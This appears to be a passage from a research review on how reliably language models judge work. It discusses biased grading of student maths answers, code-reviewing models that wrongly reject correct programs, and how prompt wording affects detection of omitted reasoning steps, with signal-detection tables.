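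The study does not report whether the critics could solve the problems unaided, but the problems' difficulty cannot explain why the critics marked students' answers less accurately than models' answers, because students and models answered the same problems. Untidy writing doesn't seem to explain it either. Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 badly marked student answers in a standard style, and Gemini was still wrong by at least 2 marks on 88.9 percent of them. Telling Gemini to verify the work before scoring raised its rate of errors that large on student answers from 28.7 to 34.8 percent.

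### Rejecting correct programs

Models that check computer programs can have the opposite bias. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a task description and a program, and asked whether the program met the description. Each task had a correct program and one with a bug. The models could not run the programs.

The researchers asked only for "yes" or "no" in the shortest prompt, and in the longest they also asked the model to explain and fix any fault it found. The table shows the results for four models on the HumanEval programming tasks. The d' and c values are calculated from the published rates.

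| Critic | Prompt | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Short | 2.4% | 26.2% | 2.61 | −0.67 |
| | Long | 0.0% | 73.2% | 2.12 | −1.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Short | 2.4% | 26.2% | 2.61 | −0.67 |
| | Long | 0.6% | 36.0% | 2.86 | −1.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Short | 8.5% | 25.6% | 2.03 | −0.36 |
| | Long | 5.5% | 34.1% | 2.01 | −0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Short | 17.1% | 57.3% | 0.77 | −0.57 |
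| | Long | 6.1% | 84.1% | 0.55 | −1.27 |

Every value of c is negative, so these critics were biased toward judging programs wrong. With the short prompt, GPT-4o rejected 43 correct programs and accepted 4 buggy ones. With the long prompt, it caught those 4 but rejected 77 more correct programs. The longer prompt mostly made the critics stricter, without making them much better at telling correct programs from buggy ones.

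The wording of the prompt may explain this. The model had to give its verdict before any explanation, so writing the explanation could not have changed the verdict. But the long prompt asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was "no", which may have suggested that the program had a fault.

Jin and Chen also classified 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs. Of these, 48.2 percent attributed the rejection to faulty logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1 percent cited a requirement that was not in the description. Some descriptions may have been vague enough to justify a rejection, but vagueness is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o's false rejection rate nearly tripled on the same programs.

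These results are strong evidence that seeing a finished solution does not always make a critic more likely to accept it. They are weaker evidence about how critics handle persuasive mistakes, because many of the bugs were small changes inserted into correct programs. The main comparison also does not include the critics solving the problems unaided, so it cannot show whether they accepted bugs in programs they could have written correctly.

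### Finding what a solution leaves out

A missing step is harder to spot than a false one because there is no wrong statement to find, and it can also be harder to penalise. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, a student gave the correct area of a triangle but skipped the algebra that determined its sides. Gemini flagged the missing algebra but graded the solution as if the student had done it, giving full marks where the experts gave 9 out of 14.

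In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied missing steps in moral reasoning. They took chains of thought that models had written to reach moral judgements about pictures and short descriptions of social situations. They removed an important step from some chains and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others. Six models then checked the chains for errors and detected 30 to 68 percent of the omissions, compared with 70 to 94 percent of the contradictions. People also found omissions hardest, noticing 39 percent of them.

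How the researchers asked the question made a large difference, as the table shows for three prompts. As in the code study, d' and c are calculated from the published rates.

| Prompt | Omissions detected | Intact chains wrongly flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Description of the types of error | 79% | 20% | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Specific question about omissions | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

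Describing the types of error to the critic made it better at recognising omissions. It detected 79 percent of them, up from 31 percent, without raising more false alarms. Asking specifically about omissions raised detection further, but the critic then flagged half of the intact chains. Compared with the description of error types, that prompt made the critic stricter and slightly worse at distinguishing intact chains from those with omissions.

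A critic may therefore miss an omission that it could recognise if it were told to look for it. This is a simpler explanation than anchoring for some of the gaps that critics miss in proofs. Chance also affects which omissions a critic finds. When Park and colleagues asked the critic five times about each of the same 50 chains with omissions, it identified the omission in 28.4 percent of its replies but found 42 percent of the omissions at least once.

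This study did not include unaided solving, which would be a poor baseline for moral questions on which people disagree. The prompt may also have a different effect in mathematics. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking guide that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof, and its marks hardly changed. The correlation between its marks and the experts' was 0.67 with the stricter guide and 0.69 with the ordinary one.
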